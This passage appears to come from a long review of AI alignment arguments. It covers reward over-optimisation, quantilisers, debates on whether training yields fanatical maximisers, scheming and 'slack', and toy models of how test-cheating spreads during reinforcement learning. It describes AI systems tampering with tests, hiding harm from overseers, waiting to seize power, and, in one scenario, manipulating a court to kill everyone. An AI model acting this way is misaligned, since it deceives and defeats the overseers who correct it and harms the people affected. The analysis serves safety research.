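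Ngo and Shah never agreed on how much weight to give an argument that doesn't include probabilities. Ngo compared such an argument to saying that everyone will die if humanity forgets to eat in 2021, which is true but gives nobody a reason to act. Shah answered that getting people to eat requires no research, whereas nobody knew how to solve the problem he had described. He guessed that they expected much the same future and that he was happier with abstract arguments than Ngo was.

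Nobody in the exchange defended the view that imperfect optimisation makes AI safe, although Fodor's remark about settling for "good enough" came close. Judging that view requires knowing how results change when optimisation stops short of the optimum.

### How the true score rises and falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a coding agent can produce a million different repairs for a fault. Of these, 999,900 are honest attempts whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and their automatic scores equal their true values. The other 100 tamper with the tests, so they score 20 but have a true value of −20. A selection procedure ranks the repairs by score and picks one at random from the top.

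| Picked from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All repairs | 5.0 |
| Top 10% | 9.5 |
| Top 1% | 9.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 7.0 |
| Top 0.01% | −20 |

Choosing more strictly by a proxy score improves the true objective at first, but going too far makes it much worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model, a network that rates answers, in place of human judgement, and treated its ratings as the true score. They trained other reward models to imitate those ratings, and then optimised a language model to score well on the imitations, which served as proxies.

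They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The alternative was reinforcement learning with the proxy score as the reward. For both they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. With *d* for the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted the true score, counted from the original model's level:

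best-of-*n*: true score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: true score = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. For best-of-*n* with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the true score is 0.9 at *d* = 1, peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5, falls to 1.6 at *d* = 8, and returns to its starting value of zero at *d* = 10. Beyond that, the model is worse than it was before optimisation. The proxy score can keep rising throughout.

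With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at about 1.4 when *d* = 2.7 and returns to zero when *d* = 7.4. Whatever the constants, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the value of *d* at its peak, compared with exactly twice for best-of-*n*.

Best-of-*n* also increases *d* slowly as *n* grows. Its KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a *d* of only about 2.4. Reaching the peak at *d* = 5 in the invented example would take about 200 billion answers. Someone using best-of-*n* there would stop before the peak because sampling costs money. An accidental limit like this can help, but only if it falls before the peak.

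The distance to the peak depends on the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that *a* and *b* changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy reward model, which let them predict the true score. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimisation, but they over-optimised by about the same amount and peaked at about the same distance. If more capable models automatically exploited a flawed proxy harder, one would expect them to peak earlier.

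They also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard. At a given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true score. In that experiment, a developer could have done as well by stopping training sooner.

These early results used a network in place of human judgement, but a similar curve appeared with a different kind of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The researchers had GPT-4 judge whether the model's answers beat human-written ones, and used the model's win rate as the true score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic.

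Models are known to please judges with answers that are longer but no better, so the researchers corrected for length. The correction changed the win rates at each distance but did not cure over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. They also found that smaller models, and models allowed to move only a short distance, relied more on simple features such as length. So a weaker optimiser does not always exploit a proxy less, since it may learn the crudest part of the proxy because that is the easiest to learn.

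### A limit with a guarantee

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a deliberately limited optimiser called a quantiliser. It begins with a base distribution, which is a set of possible actions, such as those a person might take in its position, with a probability for each. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution. The table of repairs shows what happens as *q* shrinks from 1 to 0.0001.

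Taylor proved that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution

The proof is that picking from the top tenth makes each action at most ten times as likely as before, so it can make the average harm at most ten times as large. The bound is unusually attractive because it holds even for harms that the designers never thought of.

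In the repair example, a random pick from the base distribution tampers with the tests 0.01% of the time. If each case costs $50,000 to fix, the expected cost is $5. At *q* = 0.1 the bound is $50, and the actual expected cost is the same because every tampered repair ranks in the top tenth. Lowering *q* to 0.01 raises the bound to $500 but raises the average true value only from 9.5 to 9.7, so a cautious designer would probably stay at 0.1.

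Best-of-*n* selection has a similar guarantee. The chosen answer is one of *n* ordinary draws, so no kind of answer can become more than *n* times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, even when the KL divergence from the original model is small. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million attempts, and training raises this to one in ten while leaving the relative frequencies of its other behaviours unchanged. The KL divergence is then only about 1.06. A quantiliser with the same KL divergence would choose from the top 35% of actions and could make the disaster at most about three times as likely, whereas training made it 100,000 times as likely.

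A limit that someone designed differs in this way from one that training happens to leave. An agent whose training ended early may never have discovered tampering. Or it may have discovered tampering first, because editing one line of a test is easier than fixing a bug that spans forty files. In that case, the weak search has made tampering much more common than it would be by chance, and further training with a better scoring procedure might have removed it. No value of *q* describes such a run, so nobody can calculate how bad the result could be.

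Quantilisers also have serious weaknesses. The bound is only useful if the base distribution is safe. If people in the agent's position would cause a disaster 1% of the time, then at *q* = 0.01 the bound allows a disaster every time. Long tasks are also a problem, because an agent that picks from the top tenth separately at each of five steps can make a particular harmful sequence of five actions 100,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

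Choosing whole plans at once avoids that multiplication, but it only works if good plans are common enough in the base distribution to be found. If a person would find a working plan once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser that reliably finds one must use a *q* of about one in a billion, which makes its bound too loose to be useful. The guarantee is therefore strongest for tasks that people can already do fairly well, and it weakens as tasks approach the superhuman work that developers most want from advanced AI.

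### The case for limiting all general-purpose AI

Maier and colleagues argue that developers need a "principled limit" on how hard they optimise any general-purpose system. They begin with the three training errors that make the Objective Satisfaction Assumption false. Formally, the assumption is that no possible function has a lower loss than the trained model across all the situations the model could meet.

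The assumption is so strict that its failure implies little. A model that mislabels one photograph in a million violates it, and so does a model that pursues an entirely wrong goal. The argument therefore depends on the next step, where Maier and colleagues apply recent mathematical results on Goodhart's law by El-Mhamdi and co-authors.

Those results concern whether extreme gaps between a proxy score and the true value are more or less common than extreme true values. When extreme true values are more common, selecting hard on the proxy keeps finding better systems. As extreme gaps become more common, the proxy stops being useful for choosing among the top scorers, and eventually higher scores go with lower true value. The mathematicians call this worst case strong Goodhart. The table of repairs shows it, and in some versions the true value falls without limit.

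Maier and colleagues call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI because a proxy leaves many things unmeasured, and the gap between the proxy and the real goal can grow along any of them. The worry is reasonable, but the argument is informal, and the theorems hold only for particular families of probability distributions. Without knowing how common extreme gaps are, we can't conclude that they are common enough to produce the worst case.

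The theorems also describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter, so Ngo's complaint about limit cases applies to them too. But many real rewards have a ceiling. If an agent earns 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, selection can't get any stricter once every attempt passes. The theorems do not predict which way of passing the agent has learned, which is what matters at that point.

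Maier and colleagues also assume that nobody can predict the point at which further optimisation starts to make results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could predict it from the size of the proxy, but only because they had built the true score themselves. Real developers can still ask people to rate a system's work during training and stop when the ratings fall. This works for faults that people notice in time to correct, but not for a system that behaves well only while it is being tested, or for a flaw that first appears after release. The argument is therefore strongest for these failures, which would be the hardest to reverse.

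Maier and colleagues argue that a bad proxy can lead to loss of control because systems that keep themselves running and resist modification can reach higher scores, so optimisation favours resistance. This holds only if resistance raises the score during training. A coding agent that nobody interrupts during training can't score higher by resisting interruption. It might still resist later if it has learned to plan ahead for a goal that interruption would frustrate, but that would result from how its learning generalised, not from selection for resistance. Maier and colleagues do say that their conclusion depends on instrumental goals emerging.

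Their proposed limits are to stop training early or restrict the model's size. Early stopping adds to the optimisation error and a smaller model adds to the approximation error, which are two of the shortfalls their argument started from. This is consistent, because fitting a bad objective less closely can be an improvement, but it means that a model's failure to satisfy its objective can sometimes be a protection rather than a danger. Restricting size could also backfire, because there is evidence that smaller models rely more heavily on crude features such as length.

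The proposal also has no equivalent of Taylor's *q*. Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, so they cannot say where the limit should go or whether existing systems have already passed it.

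## The case that training selects against fanatical maximisers, 2022 to 2023

Limits on optimisation would be less urgent if training already tended to weed out single-minded optimisers. Four writers argued for something like this in 2022 and 2023, mostly on internet forums where AI safety researchers debate. Alex Turner discussed what reward does to a network, and a blogger called nostalgebraist discussed whether capable minds need a fixed goal. Katja Grace considered what customers will pay for, and a forum writer called titotal considered which systems developers delete. titotal called single-minded optimisers "fanatical". The four arguments are independent and fail in different circumstances.

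### What reward does

Turner had a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory and had previously believed that trained agents try to maximise reward. He argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this belief was mistaken, because reward is a cause of what an agent learns and not the agent's goal. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that delivers reward whenever it succeeds. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the success, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. It would strengthen an interest in the button only if that interest had helped to produce the behaviour.

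The simplest of the training methods he had in mind changes the parameters after each action by

change in θ = step size × reward × ∇θ log π(action | situation)

where π is the policy and the last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more likely. Reward is only a multiplier that sets how far to move. The network need not represent it at all, and an action that the robot never tries contributes nothing.

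Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for binning rubbish and would get 100 for pressing the button itself, but at the start of training it presses the button in only one in a million episodes. Over 10,000 episodes, there is a 99% chance that it never presses it. In that case, the behaviour with the highest reward has no influence on training, while thousands of rewards for binning rubbish strengthen the habit of tidying.

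Turner called an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He accepted that training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, but argued that it favours whatever goes along with reward just as strongly. If the goal is always the only red object in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward and for seeking red things. He added that a clever robot that cared about tidying would have a reason not to press its reward button, because pressing it would retrain the robot to care about the button instead.

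Some of the researchers behind the 2019 paper on learned optimisers replied that they had already made this point. A commenter who was apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more damaging objection. He argued that if a system understands the world well, doing whatever will be rewarded should earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour it. The two policies differ whenever the scoring procedure makes a mistake. For example, when a faulty test rejects a correct program, an agent that aims to write correct programs loses reward that an agent aiming at reward would have earned. In Turner's example, the robot stays interested in tidying because its trainer never presses the button at the wrong time.

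The choice of algorithm matters too. *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern, who held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay covers methods that strengthen actions the agent has tried. Other methods give the agent a model that predicts an action's reward, and let it plan with those predictions. A robot that plans this way could press the button as soon as it worked out that pressing was worth 100, without having to stumble on it first.

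Language models fall between these cases. Developers often train them with methods like those Turner discussed, but only after pretraining them on text that includes discussion of rewards, tests and cheating. If such a model presses the button once in 1,000 episodes, 10,000 episodes will include about ten presses, and each will push the parameters 100 times as hard as tidying a piece of rubbish. Turner conceded in a later retrospective that in 2022 he had not understood how much pretraining would teach a model about reward, and he withdrew his argument that an agent early in training could have no reward-focused thoughts to reinforce.

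He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser. He says he would be proved wrong if a system, without being told to, chose reward over the task in more than 70% of clear choices across varied tasks, and also interfered with the reward signal itself. In support of his prediction, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that such behaviour was rare, but it also shows that it can occur.

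Later models often cheat on tests. Turner classes this as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the task as scored in an unintended way. The impossible coding tasks support his distinction, because the models cheated even though nobody was training them during that evaluation and a pass earned them no reward. They may have been acting on an aim or a habit that earlier training had strengthened. But the distinction gives a user little protection, because an agent that rewrites a test out of habit does as much damage as one that wants the reward. The distinction also becomes unclear when the test is the scoring procedure, since editing the test then changes the reward signal.

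### Whether a capable mind needs a fixed goal

An agent that doesn't care about reward might still pursue some other goal to the exclusion of everything else. People discussing AI risk often picture a system with an inner layer of abilities, such as playing chess or devising proofs, and an outer layer that contains one permanent goal and determines which abilities to use. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), nostalgebraist called the outer layer a "wrapper" and asked why anyone should expect it to exist.

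The wrapper does not explain why the system is good at anything, since wanting paperclips does not make it good at chess. Humans outstripped the other apes without a wrapper. People can plan across many parts of life, but their goals change over the years and they often welcome the change, whereas a system with a wrapper would try to prevent it. An AI without a wrapper might likewise be unsure of its values and open to persuasion. nostalgebraist thought such systems could still displace humans as the dominant species, but regarded disaster as inevitable only with a wrapper.

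Two answers to the question *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* set out the main disagreement. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected unstable goals to become stable. His example was Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, because otherwise the werewolf will undo her work. Or the two could agree to become a single being that pursues a compromise between their goals.

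This works for Alice because both of her selves have plans that extend past the next full moon, and each can ruin the other's plans. A coding agent that is cautious with customer data and reckless with test files has no such conflict to resolve, because its two tendencies apply in different situations and neither has to involve any view about the other.

Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, thought that learning systems typically have many values, which apply with different strength in different situations and change with experience. Someone choosing between charities for the first time gets little guidance from ordinary moral habits, so they may try out a general theory such as utilitarianism. If following the theory would then mean violating their older values, they restrict or drop it. Pope expected AI systems to develop similarly. He also thought that sufficiently intelligent parts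 of a mind should settle on a joint policy that looks from outside like maximising one utility function. Pope and Bensinger therefore disagree partly about what goes into the compromise, and a compromise among many values leaves more room for restraint than a single goal does.

An AI whose goals change could still be dangerous, however. Another respondent pointed out that a mind that keeps changing what it pursues will still find money and influence useful. In a comment on nostalgebraist's follow-up essay, Donald Hobson imagined a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Its goal can change, but not in a way that would help anyone. nostalgebraist's argument needs AI goals to respond to reasons roughly as human goals do, and human upbringing is the only process known to produce such goals reliably. They are more plausible in language models than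 in agents trained only on games, because language models learn from an enormous record of people giving each other reasons.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) argued that training itself pushes an agent towards a single goal. Habits suited to particular situations are enough while the situations are familiar. But if the agent must do well by some measure R in a huge variety of settings, including entirely new ones, pursuing any stand-in for R will eventually lead to low scores on R, and only an agent that aims at R itself will keep scoring well. Some settings will also be harsh, with few resources and little margin for error. In those, anything else the agent cares about will sometimes distract it and make it fail, so training gradually removes those other concerns.

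This argument is the strongest one against the whole position, and part of it survives criticism. A critic in the comments noted that an agent with some other goal X could understand the training process, pursue R while that was useful, and score just as well. Varied training therefore cannot guarantee that the agent cares about R. The critic also complained that anyone could dismiss a counterexample by claiming the training had not been varied enough. The critic eventually agreed that an agent in a varied world needs some general means of working out new methods, but not that one permanent goal has to control it.

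The claim about distractions is weaker than it looks because, even in a harsh setting, an agent loses nothing by leaving the test file alone if the scoring procedure rejects edited tests. The essay concedes that training may stop at a halfway point, as it says happened with humans, and would then not produce clean wrapper-minds.

nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, also argued that values, like beliefs, have to be open to revision because both concern things in the world that we may have misunderstood. Vladimir Nesov replied that this might not matter in the long run. AI systems with loose, human-like values could decide to build a single-minded optimiser, or become one, because it would make the most efficient use of the universe's resources. Turner answered that he had seen no network with a single goal active in every situation, and thought wrapper-minds "extremely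 unlikely to come into existence".

Later evidence from existing networks mostly favours Turner and nostalgebraist. The maze-solving network pursued cheese or the corner depending on where it was. GPT-5 cheated far less on the impossible tasks once it could hand them to a human, which suggests that its inclination to cheat depends heavily on circumstances. These results do not bear on Nesov's objection, which concerns what more capable systems will choose to become.

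### What customers will pay for

Even if training could produce a relentless system, companies might not want to sell it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, called a system a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes towards a goal without taking every effective opportunity to advance it. Her examples range from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Every real system falls short of the far end of this range, because exact utility maximisation requires more computation than any physical machine can do.

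Grace placed what she called weak pseudo-agents near the other end. Such a system could in principle tidy a house by following a vast number of rules of the form "if in the hallway, move north". It would do this reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. Even a system that did try to become more consistent might not succeed. Grace imagined one that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

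Buyers want AI systems to be somewhat goal-directed, since this saves them from planning every step. But if they can't state exactly what they want, a system that pursues the stated goal to the extreme will do things they dislike. Grace compared such buyers to employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. The most profitable system would then be one that gets most of the job done without costly side effects.

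Her argument depends on who bears the cost of accidents. Suppose a weakly goal-directed system earns a company 100 a year, while a more relentless one earns 130 but has a 5% chance each year of an accident that does 1,000 in damage.

| | Weakly goal-directed | Relentless |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 100 | 130 |
| Expected damage | 0 | 50 |
| Net value if the company pays for all damage | 100 | 80 |
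| Net value to the company if it pays for a tenth | 100 | 125 |

The company buys the weaker system if it pays for all the damage, but the relentless one if nine tenths of the damage falls on other people. Grace acknowledged this problem and expected companies to choose more goal-directedness than is best for society, though she saw no reason to think they would choose a very high degree of it. That seems right for frequent, moderate accidents that show up in the accounts. It is less reassuring about a rare catastrophe, which no company could pay for and which would not appear in anyone's figures beforehand.

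She also observed that drastic plans make sense only for a system that cares about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing will not stop to gather resources for playing better chess. Most commercial tasks end within days or months, so companies have limited reason to train for anything longer.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that the difficulty of the task matters more than the design of the system. A task that all of humanity has failed at needs strange new methods, almost by definition, whereas driving a car from one place to another does not. Many of the available methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. Once one party uses a capable AI to place its election advertisements, its opponent needs a system that can beat that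 AI.

Jenner and Treutlein agreed that people won't knowingly build systems that turn out badly. They worried that nobody would know in time, because the harm might build up unnoticed or because safety methods might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. This is a fair criticism of an argument that relies on customers learning from experience. Their point about difficulty is weaker, because a method can be new without being ruthless. For example, a new proof of a theorem may surprise every mathematician without requiring anyone else's money or computers. They accepted that safe routes to hard objectives should exist, but said that nobody yet knew how to build systems that keep to them. Whether superhuman work requires ruthlessness later became a separate dispute.

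Grace described what the world might look like if she was right. In one of her scenarios, most demand is for systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input without trying to bring anything about in the world. That has not happened, because developers now train and sell agents that work through long tasks. In the same scenario, training never produces an agent unexpectedly, which is hard to test now that developers produce agents on purpose.

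Another scenario has fared better, though only in part. In it, Grace describes many "pseudo-agents", systems that make plans and pursue goals such as making the supermarket chain Walmart profitable, but show no wish to reorganise the universe to do so. Agents that hand over an impossible task when they are allowed to are behaving like pseudo-agents. But Grace also expected such systems to do anything shocking only rarely, and an agent that passes a test by inventing an object equal to everything has sought out a strange way to succeed.

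### The paint factory

titotal combined a point about search with a point about survival. Training tends to climb to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest. And people are watching. If a system does something terrible, they switch it off, and its way of behaving goes no further.

In titotal's example, an AI runs a paint factory, is rewarded for red paint, and keeps trying new methods at work. It cuts off the arm of Bob, the security guard, finds that this yields red liquid, and does the same to his colleagues. Its owners then delete it. A system that arranged only an occasional "accident" might escape notice and keep its gains. He therefore pictured a small peak of hidden harm, which he named "mount nefarious", followed by a wide "deletion valley" where more harm only brings deletion sooner. Far beyond the valley is an enormous peak where the AI has defeated humanity and nobody is left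 to delete it.

Suppose an obedient system makes 100 units of paint over its working life. A system that does small hidden harms would make 120, but has a 10% chance of being caught and ending with nothing, so its expected output is 108. An open takeover yields nothing if it fails. If it succeeds, it yields a million units for a system that wants as much red paint as possible, everywhere and forever, but perhaps 200 for a system that cares only about this factory's output over the next few years.

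| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Obedience | Hidden harm | Takeover, unlimited goal | Takeover, limited goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 108 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 108 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 108 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 108 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 9 in 10 | 100 | 108 | 900,000 | 180 |

The system with the unlimited goal does best by attempting a takeover once its chance of success passes about 1 in 9,300, while the system with the limited goal should wait until the chance passes 54%. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, only the fanatic would rebel, and developers would expect to delete 999 of every 1,000 fanatics that tried. The fanatic acts far too early because success would be worth so much to it. titotal concluded that as systems slowly become more capable, fanatics will keep exposing themselves while they are still weak enough to stop.

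With these numbers, however, hidden harm does better than obedience until the chance of being caught reaches one in six, and titotal agreed that such harm would be very hard to train away. He thought recommendation systems had already done something similar by radicalising viewers to increase watch time.

The best objection is that deletion removes only the systems that act too early. Suppose one system will never attempt a takeover and another will attempt it when the chance of success passes 90%. While the chance is low, both behave perfectly and developers keep both, so selection does not favour the first. A surviving system may hold back because of its values, or because it calculates that an attempt would probably fail, in which case it will act once it is strong enough.

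Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, described how this could happen in an interview that a reader quoted under titotal's essay. In her example, a model copies the answers to the tests into its code and falsifies some financial records. Its developers discover the copied answers and penalise it for them, but they miss the records, which still earn reward. When the model next writes honest code, it may have learned not to deceive, or only which deceptions people notice. Cotra expected a messy mixture of the two, because the deceptions that developers catch are not a random sample.

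titotal's answer was that the general rule is easier to learn. "Don't kill more than some number of people" is simpler than the same rule with an exception for killing all eight billion. Every correction during training concerns harm on a smaller scale, at a time when total victory isn't possible, so nothing teaches the exception. By the time a takeover became feasible, the system's habits would have formed in a world where it never was.

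This is persuasive for a system that works by learned rules, but a system that plans towards a goal does not need to learn the exception. "Do whatever produces the most paint" is also a short rule, and a system with that rule and an accurate picture of the world would obey until it could rebel successfully. It would not have to cross the valley step by step either, because it could foresee the far peak and wait. So the answer depends on whether training has already produced a planner with a far-reaching goal, which the other three writers doubted.

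titotal did have a reason to think that waiting is costly. Suppose the factory's owners decide to switch to blue paint and will retrain the AI accordingly. A system devoted to red paint faces the end of everything it cares about and has to rebel now, whatever its odds. A system with looser goals accepts the upgrade. If owners made such a change with a chance of one half each year, a fanatic that needed five years to prepare would have about a 3% chance of getting them. Plotting also takes time away from the paint, so an undistracted rival would look like the better product. These pressures are real, but a planner that could hide its goal through retraining, or whose goal its successors shared, would escape the first of them.

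The argument also assumes, as titotal stated at the outset, that AI improves gradually and that taking over the world is hard. If AI jumped from harmless to unstoppable, it would skip the valley. Even if AI improves gradually, its chance of taking over could rise quickly or slowly. A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's reply argued that it might not rise much, because people will get better at controlling AI and can use other AI systems to help. One of the two answered that AI would probably improve faster than people's ability to handle it.

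titotal wrote in 2023 that no current model showed any sign of fanaticism, and that more computing power alone gave little reason to expect it. The part of his picture that later models have clearly borne out is the small peak of hidden harm. Cotra's example was more exact still: within about two years, coding models were recognising the inputs of particular tests and returning the expected answers.

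In the exceptions titotal allows, people cause the failure by rewarding bad conduct, overlooking it, or building a fanatical AI on purpose. A dictator trains a military AI on a criminal gang, then on rebels, then on a whole country, and rewards it for each victory, so it has no reason to hesitate to use a weapon that kills nearly everyone. A company's AI sabotages competitors, and the chief executive guesses what has happened but says nothing because the share price is rising. In the last case, a worried safety researcher has a single-minded AI built and orders it to prevent unsafe AI within the law. It works for years without visible fault, then manipulates the Supreme Court into making murder legal for one day and kills everyone on that day.

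The researcher's AI gets past the deletion valley by hiding its plans until it can win. In the other two stories, the valley can be crossed because somebody in charge rewards or overlooks the intermediate steps. A smaller version of this can happen even when developers aren't ruthless. A scoring procedure that rewards every passed test without checking how the agent passed it also rewards tampering, just as the silent chief executive rewards sabotage.

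## How hard training presses, and what it selects for, 2023 to 2026

A scoring procedure that rewards tampering produces an agent that tampers only if the agent tries it during training and the training pressure is strong enough for tampering to displace honest work. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether advanced systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. He found that many of the arguments depended on slack, which is how far training tolerates behaviour that earns less reward than it could.

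### What slack depends on

In the section *On "slack" in training*, Carlsmith compares a low-slack process to a financial firm that sacks anyone whose profits slip, and a high-slack process to one whose staff drink martinis at lunch and only have to make some money sometimes. He admits he can't make the idea much more precise, and that it may turn out to be misleading.

He expects slack to vary by training stage, and guesses that pretraining leaves less of it than the reinforcement learning that follows. He also thinks developers can probably reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

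Low slack can favour systems that aim at reward itself. Suppose a coding agent trains on 1,000 tasks, and 20 of them have faulty tests that reject correct programs. An agent that cares about correct programs passes 980, and an equally skilled agent that cares about its score passes all 1,000. If training is sensitive to a difference of 2%, it will tend to replace the first agent with the second. In Carlsmith's own example, a system trained to help with science develops a general curiosity. Curiosity would sometimes distract it from helping, so a low-slack process would weaken that curiosity.

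However, low slack does not remove every unintended goal. In CoinRun, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in training, so more training pressure would not have favored one goal over the other. Carlsmith therefore treats the variety of training situations separately from slack.

He leans towards wanting less slack, because developers can then be more confident about what kind of system they will get. He suspects it is wishful thinking to admit that the scoring is flawed but hope the system will learn good behaviour anyway. Slack lets a system depart from the maximum reward, but he doubts it would depart in the direction its designers wanted. His doubt is reasonable, but in the example of the 20 faulty tests, less slack only makes developers more confident of getting the wrong agent.

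### How long a rare cheat takes to spread

A small model makes the idea of slack more exact. An agent can do honest work or cheat. It cheats with probability *p*, and cheating pays *D* more on average. Two adjustable numbers, *c* for cheating and *h* for honest work, set the probability through the softmax function:

*p* = e^*c* / (e^*c* + e^*h*)

The log-odds of cheating, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), are then simply *c* − *h*.

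Assume exact gradient ascent, meaning that each update uses the true average reward of both actions, even one the agent hardly ever takes. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for such a policy. Each action's number changes by the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. Cheating pays (1 − *p*)*D* more than the average, and honest work pays *pD* less. With a step size of 1, the changes are

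change in *c* = *p*(1 − *p*)*D*

change in *h* = −*p*(1 − *p*)*D*

change in log-odds = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*D*

While cheating is rare, its probability *p* grows by about 2*Dp*² per step, so 1/*p* falls by about 2*D* per step. Cheating therefore becomes common after roughly 1/(2*Dp*₀) steps, where *p*₀ is its starting probability.

| Starting probability of cheating | Steps if cheating pays 0.02 more | Steps if cheating pays 0.5 more |
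|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 |

A run of 100,000 steps thus leaves plenty of slack for an agent that passes up a rare cheat worth 0.02, but none for one that passes up a cheat worth 0.5. The amount of slack in a training process depends on how much the cheat is worth and how often the agent takes it at the start of training.

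Most of the change comes at the end. In the slowest case in the table, the cheat's probability takes 125,000 steps to double to 1 in 5,000. It reaches 1 in 1,000 after about 225,000 steps and 1 in 100 after about 248,000. It then rises to one half in fewer than 3,000 more steps. A developer who checked 1,000 episodes at the halfway point would probably see no cheating.

Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action has a starting probability of 5% and the second best has 1%, the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 steps. If those probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

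Real training samples episodes instead of using exact averages, so a cheat that never occurs has no effect on training, as with Turner's robot and its reward button. A cheat with a probability of one in a million has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 100,000 episodes. Sampling also makes the result depend partly on luck, because one early success can make a rare action much more likely.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, studies both effects in a slightly larger model. The agent can fail and earn 0, do the task faithfully and earn 0.8 on average, or cheat and earn 1. With exact gradients, an agent that starts out equally likely to cheat and to work faithfully learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the agent learns faithful work first, but it still moves to cheating with enough further training. With sampling,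 runs from the same starting point can end differently. Some starting points that look safe under exact gradients lead to cheating when the agent happens to cheat early in training.

Developers can also limit how much training increases cheating, however long it lasts. One common safeguard, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested, penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. In the two-action model, a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence means that training can multiply the odds of cheating by at most e^(*D*/β), where *D* is the extra reward from cheating. With β = 0.1 and a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability of cheating levels off at about 1 in 8,000 if *D* is 0.02, and at about 1.5% if *D* is 0.5. But a new, honest method that started out equally rare and earned the same extra reward would level off at the same probability.

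### Many tasks at once

In the two-action model, honest skill never improves, the scoring never changes, and the agent cannot plan. The model's most serious omission is generalisation between tasks, because in a real network the same parameters help determine behaviour in thousands of situations.

Suppose that 100 tasks each contain a different cheat worth 0.02, and that the agent finds these cheats by reasoning about what the grader will check. At first, it does this with probability 1 in 10,000 on each task. If one shared setting controls this reasoning habit, and each training step adds up the updates from all the tasks, the habit becomes common after 2,500 steps. A cheat that is useful on only one task would need 250,000 steps.

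Sharing across tasks can also protect against cheating. Suppose a general inclination to cheat gains 0.5 on one task but loses 0.02 on each of 99 others, where the grader catches it. The total is −1.48, so the inclination weakens, even on the task where cheating raises the score.

*Physics of RL* develops a fuller model of this kind. In it, an agent can approach each task by thinking about the reward or by using a skill specific to the task, and practice on one task carries over to similar ones. If thinking about the reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, then training on more varied tasks makes it more likely to become the agent's main approach. The rarer this approach is at the start, the more varied the tasks need to be for it to take over.

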